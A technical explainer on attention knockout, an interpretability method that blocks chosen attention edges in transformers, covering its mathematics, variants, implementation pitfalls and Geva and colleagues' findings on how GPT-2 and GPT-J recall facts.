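# Attention knockout: blocking information flow between token positions

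## How information moves between tokens in a transformer

Attention knockout is a method for testing how information moves through a trained transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The experimenter blocks chosen positions in the input from drawing on chosen earlier positions, in chosen layers, and measures how the model's output changes. A large change is evidence that the blocked connections carried information the model needed. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs. Its name comes from genetics, where biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method under that name and used it to trace a fact from the subject of a sentence to the model's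 answer.

Attention knockout relies on the fact that only attention moves information from one token to another within a single pass through a standard transformer.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two models Geva and colleagues studied, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Each token in the input occupies one token position, and an embedding matrix turns it into a vector. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Their version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and GPT-J has 28. Every position has its own vector at every layer, called its hidden state, so one can picture the computation as a grid with positions along one side and layers along the other.

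A layer has two main parts: an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Each part computes an update and adds it to the hidden state. With $x_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ for the attention update and $m_i^{\ell}$ for the MLP update,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}.$$

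*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so whatever one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

After the last layer, a prediction head converts the hidden state at a position into a probability for every possible next token. When a prompt stops just before the answer, the model predicts the answer from the final hidden state at the last position, so any information it uses from earlier tokens must have reached that position by then.

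### One head at one position

The attention sublayer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each head has its own weight matrices, and the sublayer's update is the sum of the heads' outputs. A head starts from the hidden states that enter the layer, after a normalization step. Call these normalized states $\hat{x}_i$. From each one the head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

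$$q_i = W_Q\hat{x}_i, \qquad k_i = W_K\hat{x}_i, \qquad v_i = W_V\hat{x}_i.$$

Take a position $t$ whose hidden state the head is about to update. This is the reading position, and it supplies the query. Any position $i$ from which it might draw is a source position, and supplies a key and a value. The head gives each pair an attention score,

$$s_{ti} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ti},$$

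where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The term $M_{ti}$ is the causal mask. It equals zero when $i$ is at or before $t$, and minus infinity when $i$ comes later, since a model that predicts the next token must not draw on the tokens after it. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's output at position $t$ is a weighted average of value vectors, multiplied by an output matrix:

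$$a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{tj}}}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i.$$

The attention weights form a square matrix with one row for each reading position and one column for each source position. The softmax normalizes each row to sum to one. The causal mask sets the scores above the diagonal to minus infinity, and the softmax turns these into weights of exactly zero. Attention knockout sets additional scores to minus infinity at entries the causal mask leaves unchanged.

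Queries and keys determine how much of each source enters the average, while values and the output matrix determine what the head extracts from it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves are separable. An attention weight therefore measures a source's share of the average, not the content that the head takes from it.

### Reading one row

Much of the early work on attention knockout uses prompts about facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and write prompts that leave out the object. For example, "The Space Needle is located in the city of" should continue with "Seattle". Geva and colleagues call the missing part the attribute, as in "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They keep only prompts that the model completes correctly. Because the answer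 is the next token, or starts with it ("Wash" for "Washington"), the experimenter can track a single probability.

For simplicity, this example treats each word of "Beats Music is owned by" as one token. The subject is "Beats Music", in positions 1 and 2, so the last subject token is "Music". The remaining words express the relation. The model predicts the answer at the last position, 5, which holds "by". This position is also part of the relation phrase, but experimenters usually treat it separately because the model gathers information from earlier positions there. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic for one head at the last position.

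| Source position | Token | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beats | 3 | 20.09 | 0.59 |
| 2 | Music | 2 | 7.39 | 0.22 |
| 3 | is | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 4 | owned | 1 | 2.72 | 0.08 |
| 5 | by | 1 | 2.72 | 0.08 |

In this row, the head at "by" takes 59 percent of its average from the value vector at "Beats", 22 percent from "Music", 3 percent from "is", and 8 percent each from "owned" and from "by" itself. It then multiplies the average by the output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "by". The row changes no other position's stream. The heavy weight on the first token is realistic. The blog post *recall and regurgitation in gpt2* plots the attention of the final token in GPT-2 XL over about 40 prompts and finds a disproportionate share on the first token, a tendency of these models that complicates knockout experiments.

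The rows above this one are shorter. The row for "Beats" has one entry, a weight of one on itself, and the row for "Music" has two. "Music" is therefore the first position that can combine both words of the name, and the only subject position that can, which is why Geva and colleagues look for the model's representation of the subject there. Because of the causal mask, at every layer the hidden state at "Music" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is owned by" or "was founded in". These states can contain a great deal about the company but nothing about which fact the prompt will ask for, so the model has to combine subject and relation at a later position.

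Each weight in the matrix corresponds to an attention edge, the link from one source position to one reading position in one head of one layer. Five tokens have fifteen edges per head, counting each position's edge to itself. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in total, so this prompt has 17,280 edges.

### Why only attention links positions

The other parts of a layer can be checked one at a time. The MLP update in GPT-2 is

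$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F\,\sigma\!\left(W_I\,(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $W_I$ and $W_F$ are the two matrices. (GPT-J computes its MLP update in parallel with attention and leaves out $a_i^{\ell}$.) The same index $i$ appears on both sides. The model applies the same two matrices at every position, but separately, and the update at "by" depends on nothing outside the column of the grid that belongs to "by", except what attention has already brought there. This is a design choice and no necessity of neural networks. As *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out, a general linear transformation could act along the sequence as well and so mix positions; the transformer's MLP acts only along the hidden dimension.

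Layer normalization also works per token, as *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) puts it. It rescales each vector using only that vector's entries. The residual addition adds each position's update to that position's old state, and the prediction head works on one state at a time.

Without attention, a transformer could predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, just an embedding and a map back to the vocabulary. At best, such a model learns which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given "Beats Music is owned by", it would have to predict the next token from "by" alone. Adding MLPs would let the model compute a more complex function of "by", but it still wouldn't have access to "Music".

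Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, turn the premise into a theorem. They want to know which parts of a prompt can influence a model's output, and they begin with a single head. If a small vector $u$ is added to the normalized state at an earlier position $s$, the head's output at position $t$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta o_t \approx a_{ts}\left( W_O W_V u + \frac{q_t \cdot (W_K u)}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_O (v_s - \bar{o}_t) \right),$$

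where $\bar{o}_t$ is the weighted average of value vectors before the output matrix. The first term in the brackets is the effect through the value at $s$. The second is the effect through the key, because a different key changes the score and so shifts weight toward or away from $s$. Both carry the factor $a_{ts}$. If the weight is zero, neither channel passes a small change. Chaining this through all the layers, Xu and colleagues prove that the derivative of a later hidden state with respect to an earlier token is zero whenever no route of attention edges leads from one to the other, and they checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. A route may have several steps. "Owned" can draw on "Music" in one layer and "by" on "owned" in the next, so a single missing edge does not isolate two positions.

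It would be tempting to conclude that one can trace information by looking at the weights. The same work gives two reasons against this:

- A head can put almost all its weight on a source and pass on nothing from it. This happens if the combined matrix $W_OW_V$ is zero, or if a second head with the same weights writes the exact opposite and cancels the first.
- A tiny weight does not rule out a large influence. In one constructed head the weight on the source is about two billionths, yet a different token at that position would raise its own weight to nearly one and flip the output. The derivative misses this because it covers only small changes.

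Neither construction is necessarily common in trained models. In their data on Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues found no input that the output used but the heads read as faintly as in the second case. Still, the two cases demonstrate that attention weights show where information could travel but not what the model does with it, which is a reason to intervene. Unlike a weight that happens to be small, a weight masked with minus infinity stays at zero whatever the key is, so the mask closes both channels of that edge to large changes as well as small ones.

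The premise that information moves between positions only through attention applies to one forward pass of a standard transformer. Some newer models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which pass a running summary along the sequence, so information in these hybrids can cross positions without any attention edge.

### Activation patching

Researchers also use another intervention, activation patching, to locate information inside a model. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then repeats the second run with a hidden state copied from the first at a chosen layer and position, and measures how far the output shifts. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one state replaced by its counterpart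 from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", the copied state carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that one can also copy the output of a single head or MLP. Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing, in which the second run uses the same prompt with random noise added to the subject's embeddings. The experimenter then restores clean states one at a time to find those that bring back the right answer.

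### Which position is the "source"?

The reading position supplies the query and receives information from the source position, which supplies the key and value. Papers name these positions differently. Elhage and colleagues call the reader the "destination" and the other position the "source", which matches the direction in which information moves. Geva and colleagues use "source" for the reader and "target" for the position it attends to. They treat an attention weight as an edge from the reader to that position, opposite to the flow of information. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), which applies their method to models that take images, uses "source" for the positions attended to and "target" for the reader. *Back to the Question* (2026) follows the same convention and labels the target as the query and the source as the key.

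*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes blocking "attention from source tokens to target tokens", which could suggest that the source tokens attend, but in its formal definition the target tokens do. Papers also order the mask indices differently. Geva and colleagues put the reading position first, while *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* puts the source first. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using the terms "query tokens" and "key tokens". In activation patching, "source" refers to the whole prompt whose states the experimenter copies, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is unrelated to its meaning in attention. The safest check in any paper is to find out which tokens supply the queries.

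## What it means to cut an attention edge

Attention knockout works by adding entries to the causal mask. To cut the edge from source position $i$ to reading position $t$ in layer $\ell$, Geva and colleagues set

$$M_{ti}^{\ell,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h$$

before the softmax. The source then gets a weight of exactly zero, and the softmax rescales the other weights in the row so that they again sum to one. In that layer, position $t$ receives nothing directly from position $i$. The model's parameters stay as they were, and the cut lasts for one forward pass.

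The original paper reverses the condition on positions. Geva and colleagues require $r \leq c$, where $r$ is the reader and $c$ is the position it attends to. But their causal mask already sets every entry with $c > r$ to minus infinity, so under a literal reading, the only cut that could change anything is a position's edge to itself. Their experiments block the last position from attending to earlier ones, so the condition should be $r \geq c$. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) corrects the order in its definition. The layer index can also be confusing. Geva and colleagues write $\ell$ for the states that attention reads and $\ell+1$ for the mask, because attention in layer $\ell+1$ reads the output of layer $\ell$.

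Geva and colleagues cite a genetics textbook and a manual of gene knockout protocols for the genetic analogy behind the name. They also took inspiration from Kevin Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of a circuit in GPT-2 small. The genetic analogy is loose in one respect, because an organism that lacks a gene from conception can compensate for the loss as it develops, while a trained model isn't trained further to adapt to a cut.

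### Specifying a cut

Reproducing a cut requires knowing its reading positions, source positions, heads and layers. In *From Senses to Decisions*, a study of models that process video with sound, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) write the positions as two sets and cut every edge from one set to the other. They abbreviate this with a crossed arrow that points the way the information would have moved, so "Video $\not\to$ Question" means that the question tokens cannot attend to the video tokens.

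A set of query tokens and a set of key tokens are not always enough to specify which edges to cut. *Deneb-Vritra* studies an encoder, a transformer without a causal mask, that picks one of several answer options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model produces the option's score. Cutting the edges between all markers and all names would also stop each marker from attending to the names of competing options. The specification therefore includes a relation, such as "same option", as well as roles for the query and key tokens. With three options and one-token names, "same option" selects three edges per head instead of nine.

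The source set must also be chosen carefully. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) cut edges in models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. The text input also includes formatting tokens, such as a start marker, a newline or the template words "In:" and "Out:". Shi and colleagues group these separately from the words of the instruction, because otherwise a cut meant to test whether the model needs the instruction would also test whether it needs the formatting tokens.

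Most experiments cut the edge in all heads of a layer at once, because information blocked in one head could reach the receiving position through another. Cutting the edge in a single head tests only that head's contribution.

### Choosing the layers

Cutting an edge in a single layer gives the most precise location for an effect, but often shows little change. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position of GPT-2 from attending to the words that express the relation, cutting one layer produced no significant change, while cutting a wider range of layers did. The source position's residual stream persists across layers, so a position blocked from it in one layer may be able to get much the same information in the next.

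For this reason, Geva and colleagues cut the same edges in a window of consecutive layers, centred on layer $\ell$, and move the centre through the network. Their windows cover 9 of GPT-2's 48 layers and 5 of GPT-J's 28. Suharitdamrong and colleagues use 7 layers in a 36-layer model. All three windows cover a little under a fifth of the model's layers, though the method doesn't require this. Geva and colleagues also tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. They found the same critical regions with all but the single-layer window, and wider windows caused larger drops.

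Wider windows make it harder to tell which layer matters. A drop with a nine-layer window centred on layer 20 implicates layers 16 to 24 as a group, not layer 20 specifically. Neighbouring windows share eight of their nine layers, so the curve will look smooth even if a single layer causes the whole drop.

Cumulative cuts block attention over a range of layers, with one end of the range fixed and the other varied. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) defines two versions for a 32-layer Llama model: a forward cut covers layers 0 to $k$, and a reverse cut covers layer $k$ to the last layer. The reverse cut tests from which layer onward the reader no longer needs the source. In the model that Suharitdamrong and colleagues study, the last token's attention to video rises sharply at layer 31, but the answers did not depend on this late attention. Blocking all text tokens from both video and audio from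 layer 31 to the end left accuracy at 42.5 percent, against 42.2 percent without a cut.

Cutting attention in a growing set of layers, starting from the first, can hide the importance of later layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model in which certain trigger tokens change the output language. Intervening on one layer at a time pointed to two important layers, 0 and 17. The cumulative cuts revealed only layer 0, because disabling it already suppressed the signal and left nothing for the later cuts to remove.

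An all-layer cut removes every direct edge between the chosen positions. Shi and colleagues compare it with narrower cuts of 1, 3, 5 and 7 layers. If the all-layer cut greatly reduces performance but every narrow cut has little effect, they conclude that the pathway is probably spread over many layers. If a narrow cut causes most of the drop in performance, they treat its layers as a candidate bottleneck. In the robot model π0.5, on a set of long tasks, blocking the action positions from attending to the image in all layers reduced success from 93.5 percent to zero, and a narrow cut at the most vulnerable depth reduced it to 4 percent.

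### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the relative change in the probability of the answer,

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{cut}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}},$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ comes from the ordinary run and the answer is the token that the model predicted there. A fall from 0.50 to 0.20 gives $-0.6$, or minus 60 percent. So does a fall from 0.05 to 0.02, although the second change is much smaller in absolute terms.

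The measure cannot fall below $-1$, but it can rise as high as $(1-p_{\text{base}})/p_{\text{base}}$, which is 1 for a baseline of 0.50 and 19 for a baseline of 0.05. A few prompts with low baselines can therefore distort an average if the knockout happens to raise their probabilities. Restricting the sample to prompts that the model answers correctly helps only partly, because the top-ranked token in a vocabulary of 50,000 can still have a fairly low probability.

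Other outputs need other measures. Shi and colleagues count the robot's successful attempts. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), which studies how vision-language models represent the regions of an image, applies simple classifiers, trained beforehand and then frozen, to the hidden states after a cut. *Back to the Question* measures improvement instead of damage. It takes questions that a model gets wrong once irrelevant images are added to the prompt, and reports the fraction that the model answers correctly after a cut.

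### A complete example

Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" in GPT-J, again with one token per word, and ask whether the last position needs direct access to the subject in the upper-middle layers. A full specification would be:

- reading position: 5 ("by")
- source positions: 1 and 2 ("Beats", "Music")
- heads: all 16
- layers: 16 to 20, a five-layer window centred on layer 18
- measure: relative change in the probability of "Apple"

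The cut removes 160 edges (one reader, two sources, 16 heads, five layers) out of the 6,720 that this prompt has in GPT-J. In pseudocode:

```
function run(prompt, readers, sources, heads, layers):
    X = embed(prompt)
    for each layer L:
        for each head h:
            S = Q K^T / sqrt(d) + causal_mask
            if L in layers and h in heads:
                for t in readers, i in sources with i <= t:
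                    S[t, i] = -infinity
            A = softmax of each row of S
            output[h] = A V W_O
        X = rest of the layer, unchanged
    return next-token probabilities at the last position

p_base = run(prompt, {}, {}, {}, {})["Apple"]
p_cut  = run(prompt, {5}, {1,2}, all, {16..20})["Apple"]
change = (p_cut - p_base) / p_base
```

In layers 16 to 20, "by" can still attend to "is", "owned" and itself. Its residual stream still contains any information added from the subject in layers 1 to 15, and "by" can attend to the subject again from layer 21 on. Information from the subject can also reach "by" indirectly through "owned" throughout.

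The hidden states at the first four positions do not change at any layer, because none of them can attend to "by". The last position is a convenient reader because the cut affects only one column of the grid. If the reader were "owned", the cut could change its state and then the state of every later position that attends to it.

### How a cut differs from similar interventions

Several other interventions also take information away from a model, but they leave different things in place.

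| Intervention | What the reader can still see | What other positions can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the edges from a source to a reader | Every other source; the source itself in layers outside the cut | Everything, including the source |
| Deleting the source token from the prompt | Only the remaining tokens, in all layers | Only the remaining tokens, in all layers |
| Switching off one head at all positions | Every source, through the other heads | Every source, through the other heads |
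| Zeroing the attention layer's output at the reader | Only its own residual stream in that layer | Everything, including the reader |
| Replacing the content that one edge carries | The other sources as before, and a substitute vector from this one | Everything, with the original content |

Deleting a token changes the text. Without "Beats", the prompt reads "Music is owned by", every later token moves forward one place, and the state at "Music" no longer describes a company. Cutting the edge between "Beats" and "by" leaves the state at "Music" intact. *Deneb-Vritra* uses both interventions on the option descriptions. In one condition the descriptions are missing from the input, and in another they remain, but only the name tokens can attend to them and the markers cannot. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also test an intermediate intervention, discarding tokens partway up the network. This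 amounts to blocking all later positions from attending to those tokens from that layer onward, when earlier layers may already have passed on their content.

Switching off a head removes everything it gathers, from all sources. Experimenters often replace the head's output with an average output rather than a zero vector, so that later layers receive inputs closer to their usual ones. *Deneb-Vritra* takes the average over all token positions of 80 ordinary inputs.

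In a separate experiment called sublayer knockout, Geva and colleagues set the entire attention update at the last subject position to zero for ten consecutive layers. In other runs, they do the same to the MLP update. Without attention updates, "Music" would receive nothing from "Beats" in those layers, but the MLPs would still transform the representation already there. Cutting only the edge that lets "Music" read from "Beats" would remove less, because the head would still return the value vector at "Music" itself.

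Replacing the content that an attention edge carries leaves the edge open. In another experiment, Geva and colleagues feed the subject's states from an early layer into the attention of later layers, so the last position still attends to the subject but receives a less processed representation of it. Value zeroing also leaves the edge open, because it replaces a value vector with zeros without changing the attention weights.

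The "KV knockout" in *Language-Switching Triggers* sets both the keys and the values at the trigger positions to zero, which differs from cutting an edge in two ways. A zero key produces an attention score of zero, not minus infinity, so the trigger positions still receive some attention weight, though their zero values contribute nothing to the output. The intervention also affects every position that attends to the triggers in that layer, not just one chosen position.

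### Getting at the scores

Fast attention code often doesn't store the full matrix of scores, so the experimenter can't edit it. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, from the documentation of a widely used transformer library, lists which implementations accept a custom mask. The plain "eager" version adds a numerical mask to the scores. PyTorch's built-in version accepts either a numerical mask or one of true and false values. FlashAttention-2 and FlexAttention use their own formats and accept neither.

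The library's custom mask has a single entry in the dimension for heads, so it applies the same cut to every head, which suits an all-head knockout. Restricting the cut to certain layers takes more work because the mask must differ between layers. *From Drop-off to Recovery* does this with hooks, small functions that run just before each layer's attention module and change the scores there.

Two mistakes can produce believable but meaningless results:

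- Many masks use 1 for "attend" and 0 for "ignore". If the experimenter supplies such a mask where the code expects numbers to add to the scores, a 0 changes nothing and a 1 merely multiplies the exponential by 2.72. The mask excludes no position, and the model can even attend to later tokens.
- If someone registers a new attention function without a matching mask function, the library passes no mask at all. Unless the new function supplies the causal constraint itself, the constraint disappears without an error message.

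In both cases the output changes, and it would be easy to credit the change to the intended cut.

Each row also needs at least one open edge. The first token can attend only to itself, so cutting that edge fills its row with minus infinities, and the softmax divides zero by zero. Some implementations, including the one Shi and colleagues describe, add a large negative number instead of minus infinity. This avoids the division by zero but can be worse, because if the causal mask uses the same number, the softmax may spread the weight over all positions, including later ones.

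Some tools let experimenters edit the attention weights after the softmax. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a library that gives many models a common interface, allows this only with the slower eager attention code. Setting a weight to zero after the softmax reproduces the knockout only if the experimenter also rescales the rest of the row.

### Cuts during generation

When a model generates more than one token, the effect of a cut depends on when it is made. *DropKV* (2026) describes how the model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called the prefill, and stores the keys and values of every position in a cache. The model then generates one token at a time. For each new token, it computes a query, uses it to attend to the cached keys and values, and adds the token's own key and value to the cache.

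A cut during prefill changes the states of the chosen readers, and so changes the keys and values cached for them at later layers. These changes remain in the cache after the mask is removed, but new tokens can still attend to the source unless the experimenter extends the cut to them. *Back to the Question* applies its masks only during prefill, in layers 9 to 17 of a vision-language model for its main comparison. One of its conditions blocks every position after the final image from attending to the irrelevant images. Tokens generated after that pass could attend to those images. A cut made only during generation comes too late to stop the prompt's positions from exchanging information.

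Experiments by Shi and colleagues show that the effect of a cut can depend heavily on whether it is made during prefill or generation. On simulated spatial-relation tasks, the robot model OpenVLA succeeds in 75.5 percent of attempts. Blocking its action tokens from attending to the image in all layers during generation lowers this to 44 percent. Blocking access to the image during prefill lowers it to zero, which suggests that the prompt tokens normally collect visual information that the action tokens can use later. π0.5 shows the reverse pattern. Its success rate falls from 98.5 percent to 77 percent when the image and the instruction cannot attend to each other during prefill, and to zero when the action positions cannot attend to the image during generation. The prefill cuts differ because π0.5 lets image and text tokens attend to each other in both directions, while OpenVLA has a causal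 mask. Even so, testing only one stage would have given a misleading picture of at least one model.

### Checking the code

The most basic check is to run the modified code with an empty cut and compare its output with the original model's. *Deneb-Vritra* reports this check for an encoder with a rewritten attention function. On 48 inputs, the output scores differed by at most 0.00006, and the top answer was the same every time. The paper also reports that each row of every head's attention weights sums to one, and that replacing a layer's activations with copies of themselves changes nothing. Taking $p_{\text{base}}$ from the modified code as well keeps small numerical differences between the two versions out of $\Delta p$.

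An empty cut should leave the output unchanged, so it cannot reveal a hook that never takes effect. Dumas's library therefore also tests, whenever it loads a model, that interventions change the output. Such tests are needed because an update to Hugging Face's library changed the format in which Llama and Qwen layers return their results, which introduced silent bugs into many interpretability experiments. Dumas cautions that these tests are sanity checks and that subtle errors may survive them.

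A causal model allows two stricter tests. First, states at positions before the first reader must be identical with and without the cut. Second, if a source is cut off from all later positions in all layers, no route leads from it to the answer, so replacing the source token must not change the answer's probability by more than rounding error. A larger change means the mask fails to block at least one edge.

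Cuts that should be harmless are also useful as controls. If a mask damages the model wherever it is applied, the damage is little evidence about any particular pathway. In OpenVLA, blocking the newline token during generation lowered the success rate by 0.4 percentage points, while blocking the prompt lowered it by 70.5.

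## From the subject to the last token in factual recall

Geva and colleagues developed attention knockout to find out where a model combines the subject of a prompt with the relation. When GPT-2 XL completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it could combine them at several token positions and in any of its 48 layers. Their answer comes from two older models, GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters), but much of the later research on factual recall starts from it.

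The prompts come from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of facts. The experiments use 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, all of which the respective model completes correctly, so they don't show whether information takes the same route when a model answers incorrectly.

### Two peaks at different depths

For each prompt, the experimenters blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens, to all the other earlier tokens, or to itself. They moved the layer window through the network and recorded the relative change in the answer's probability.

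Cutting the subject edges lowered the probability most in the middle-upper layers, by up to 60 percent. Cutting the edges to the other earlier tokens lowered it most in earlier layers, by 35 to 45 percent. Both models showed the same order. The last position seems to draw on the rest of the prompt first and on the subject later.

These are averages over prompts, and even the most damaging window left about 40 percent of the probability. Part of the drop is also unrelated to factual recall, because blocking attention to the first token impairs these models' predictions whatever that token is. The layers where the drop peaks are therefore more informative than the size of the peaks.

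Geva and colleagues treat every token outside the subject as part of the relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", this groups "is" with "owned", though only "owned" identifies the fact needed to complete the prompt. The early peak shows that the last position depends on information from this group, but not which words supply it.

### The last subject token

A name often spans several tokens, and the main experiment cuts the edges to all of them together. To find out which one matters, Geva and colleagues let the last position of GPT-2 attend to only one of the subject tokens at a time. The probability of the prediction typically fell by 50 to 100 percent when that token was the first or second-to-last of the subject, but the prediction usually stayed the same when it was the last.

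For a given subject, these cuts remove the same number of edges, so the difference can't come from how much attention was cut. The difference also fits the causal mask, which lets only the last subject token combine the whole name. This comparison is the paper's clearest knockout evidence about a single position.

### Prompts that begin with the relation

Geva and colleagues repeated the main experiment separately on prompts that begin with the subject, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and on prompts where the subject comes later, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in". In the second example, part of the relation comes before the subject.

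The subject peak appeared in the same range of layers in both groups. But when relation words came before the subject, cutting the edges to the non-subject tokens did more damage, and the damage spread across all the layers. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the first token, which belongs to the relation in these prompts.

The order also changes what the subject position can contain. When the subject comes first, its state cannot depend on the question. In the WWE prompt, the subject token can attend to "headquarter", so the model could begin to select the fact at the subject position. The subject's state may therefore contain different kinds of information in the two cases, even though the similar subject peaks show that the last position depends on it at similar depths.

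### What the subject's state contains

Cutting an edge can show that it matters, but not what information passes along it. To study that information, Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection, often called the logit lens. They applied the model's prediction head to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, as if it came from the last layer, and so ranked every token in the vocabulary. For the subject "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "comics", "armor" and "Stark".

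They turned this impression into a measure called the attributes rate. For each subject $s$, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words and fragments, which left a set $A_s$ of roughly 1,100 tokens on average. With $T$ for the 50 top-ranked tokens in a projection, the rate is

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}.$$

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, meaning that about 25 of the 50 top tokens also occurred in text about the subject. Other positions stayed well below this in the intermediate and upper layers. The input embeddings explain only part of the rate at the last subject token, since even the embedding of the token with the highest rate in each subject averaged only 19.3 percent in GPT-2 and 28.6 percent in GPT-J.

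To find which components add these attributes, Geva and colleagues zeroed whole attention or MLP updates at the last subject token, a method called sublayer knockout. Removing early MLP updates lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88 percent on average, while removing attention updates lowered it by less than 30 percent. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to its last token before the model has computed which fact is needed. They call this process subject enrichment.

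### When the answer reaches the last position

If the subject's state contains many attributes, the model still has to pick one. Geva and colleagues looked for the moment of selection in the attention updates at the last position. They projected each update $a_N^{\ell}$ onto the vocabulary with the embedding matrix $E$ and recorded an extraction event whenever

$$\arg\max\left(E\,a_N^{\ell}\right) = t^{*},$$

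where $t^{*}$ is the token the model finally predicts. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with such an event in at least one layer. For attention it was 68.2 percent in GPT-2 and 76.7 percent in GPT-J. The events occurred in the same upper layers where the subject edges mattered most.

They then combined this measure with knockout:

| Cut from the last position | GPT-2, extraction rate (%) | GPT-J, extraction rate (%) |
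|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| All subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Last subject token only | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All other earlier tokens | 42.1 | 44.4 |
| The last position itself | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| All except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| All except the first token | 0 | 0 |

Cutting only the last subject token produces about 80 percent of the drop from cutting the whole subject in GPT-2, and about 73 percent in GPT-J. This agrees with the earlier test of single subject tokens.

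GPT-2 retains a rate of 44.4 percent when the last position can attend only to itself and the last subject token. Geva and colleagues also take this as a sign that the critical information is at these two positions. The evidence from GPT-J is weaker, because its rate under the same restriction is 34.8 percent, not far above the 27.8 percent without any subject token.

The extraction rate and the answer's probability measure slightly different things. Cutting the last position's edge to itself substantially lowers the extraction rate in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are both decoder-only models. Yet *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan et al., 2024) found that this cut has a negligible effect on the answer's probability in decoder-only models. A model may reach the same answer even when no single attention update ranks that answer first.

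Attention also seems to do more than copy the answer from the subject's state. At extraction events, the answer ranked 999.5 on average in the projection of that state, but first in the attention update. Feeding the subject's states from early layers into later attention lowered the extraction rate by up to 50 percent, so enrichment appears necessary. Doing the same with the other tokens' states had a weaker effect, and most of what those tokens contribute seems ready after the first layer.

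Geva and colleagues also examined the weights of individual heads. They multiplied each head's combined value and output matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides, which gives a table of the output tokens that the head promotes for each input token. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple". For 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its top ten outputs for a subject token. This is evidence that attention heads store facts too, although the match appears in only a minority of events and the tables use plain embeddings instead of the states that heads actually receive.

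### The three-step account and its evidence

Geva and colleagues used these results to propose an account of factual recall. Early MLPs enrich the last subject token with many attributes, and information about the relation moves to the last position. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation at that position as a query to extract the matching attribute from the subject. For "Beats Music is owned by", the state at "Music" would represent facts about the company, the state at "by" would represent a request for an owner, and a head would then bring "Apple" to "by".

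The account contains more claims than steps, and the evidence for them differs in kind.

| Claim | Evidence from cutting edges | Evidence from vocabulary projection |
|---|---|---|
| The last subject token supplies what the last position needs about the subject | The prediction usually survives if this subject token alone stays open | Attributes rate highest at this token |
| Its state holds many attributes, which early MLPs add | None | Attributes rate, and its 88 percent fall without early MLP updates |
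| Information about the relation arrives before information about the subject | Earlier peak for the other tokens as a group | None |
| Attention delivers the specific answer | Subject edges matter in the layers where extraction occurs | Extraction rate, the answer's rank before and after, and the heads' weights |
| The relation acts as the query that selects the answer | None that separates this from other uses of the relation | Extraction falls without the relation tokens |

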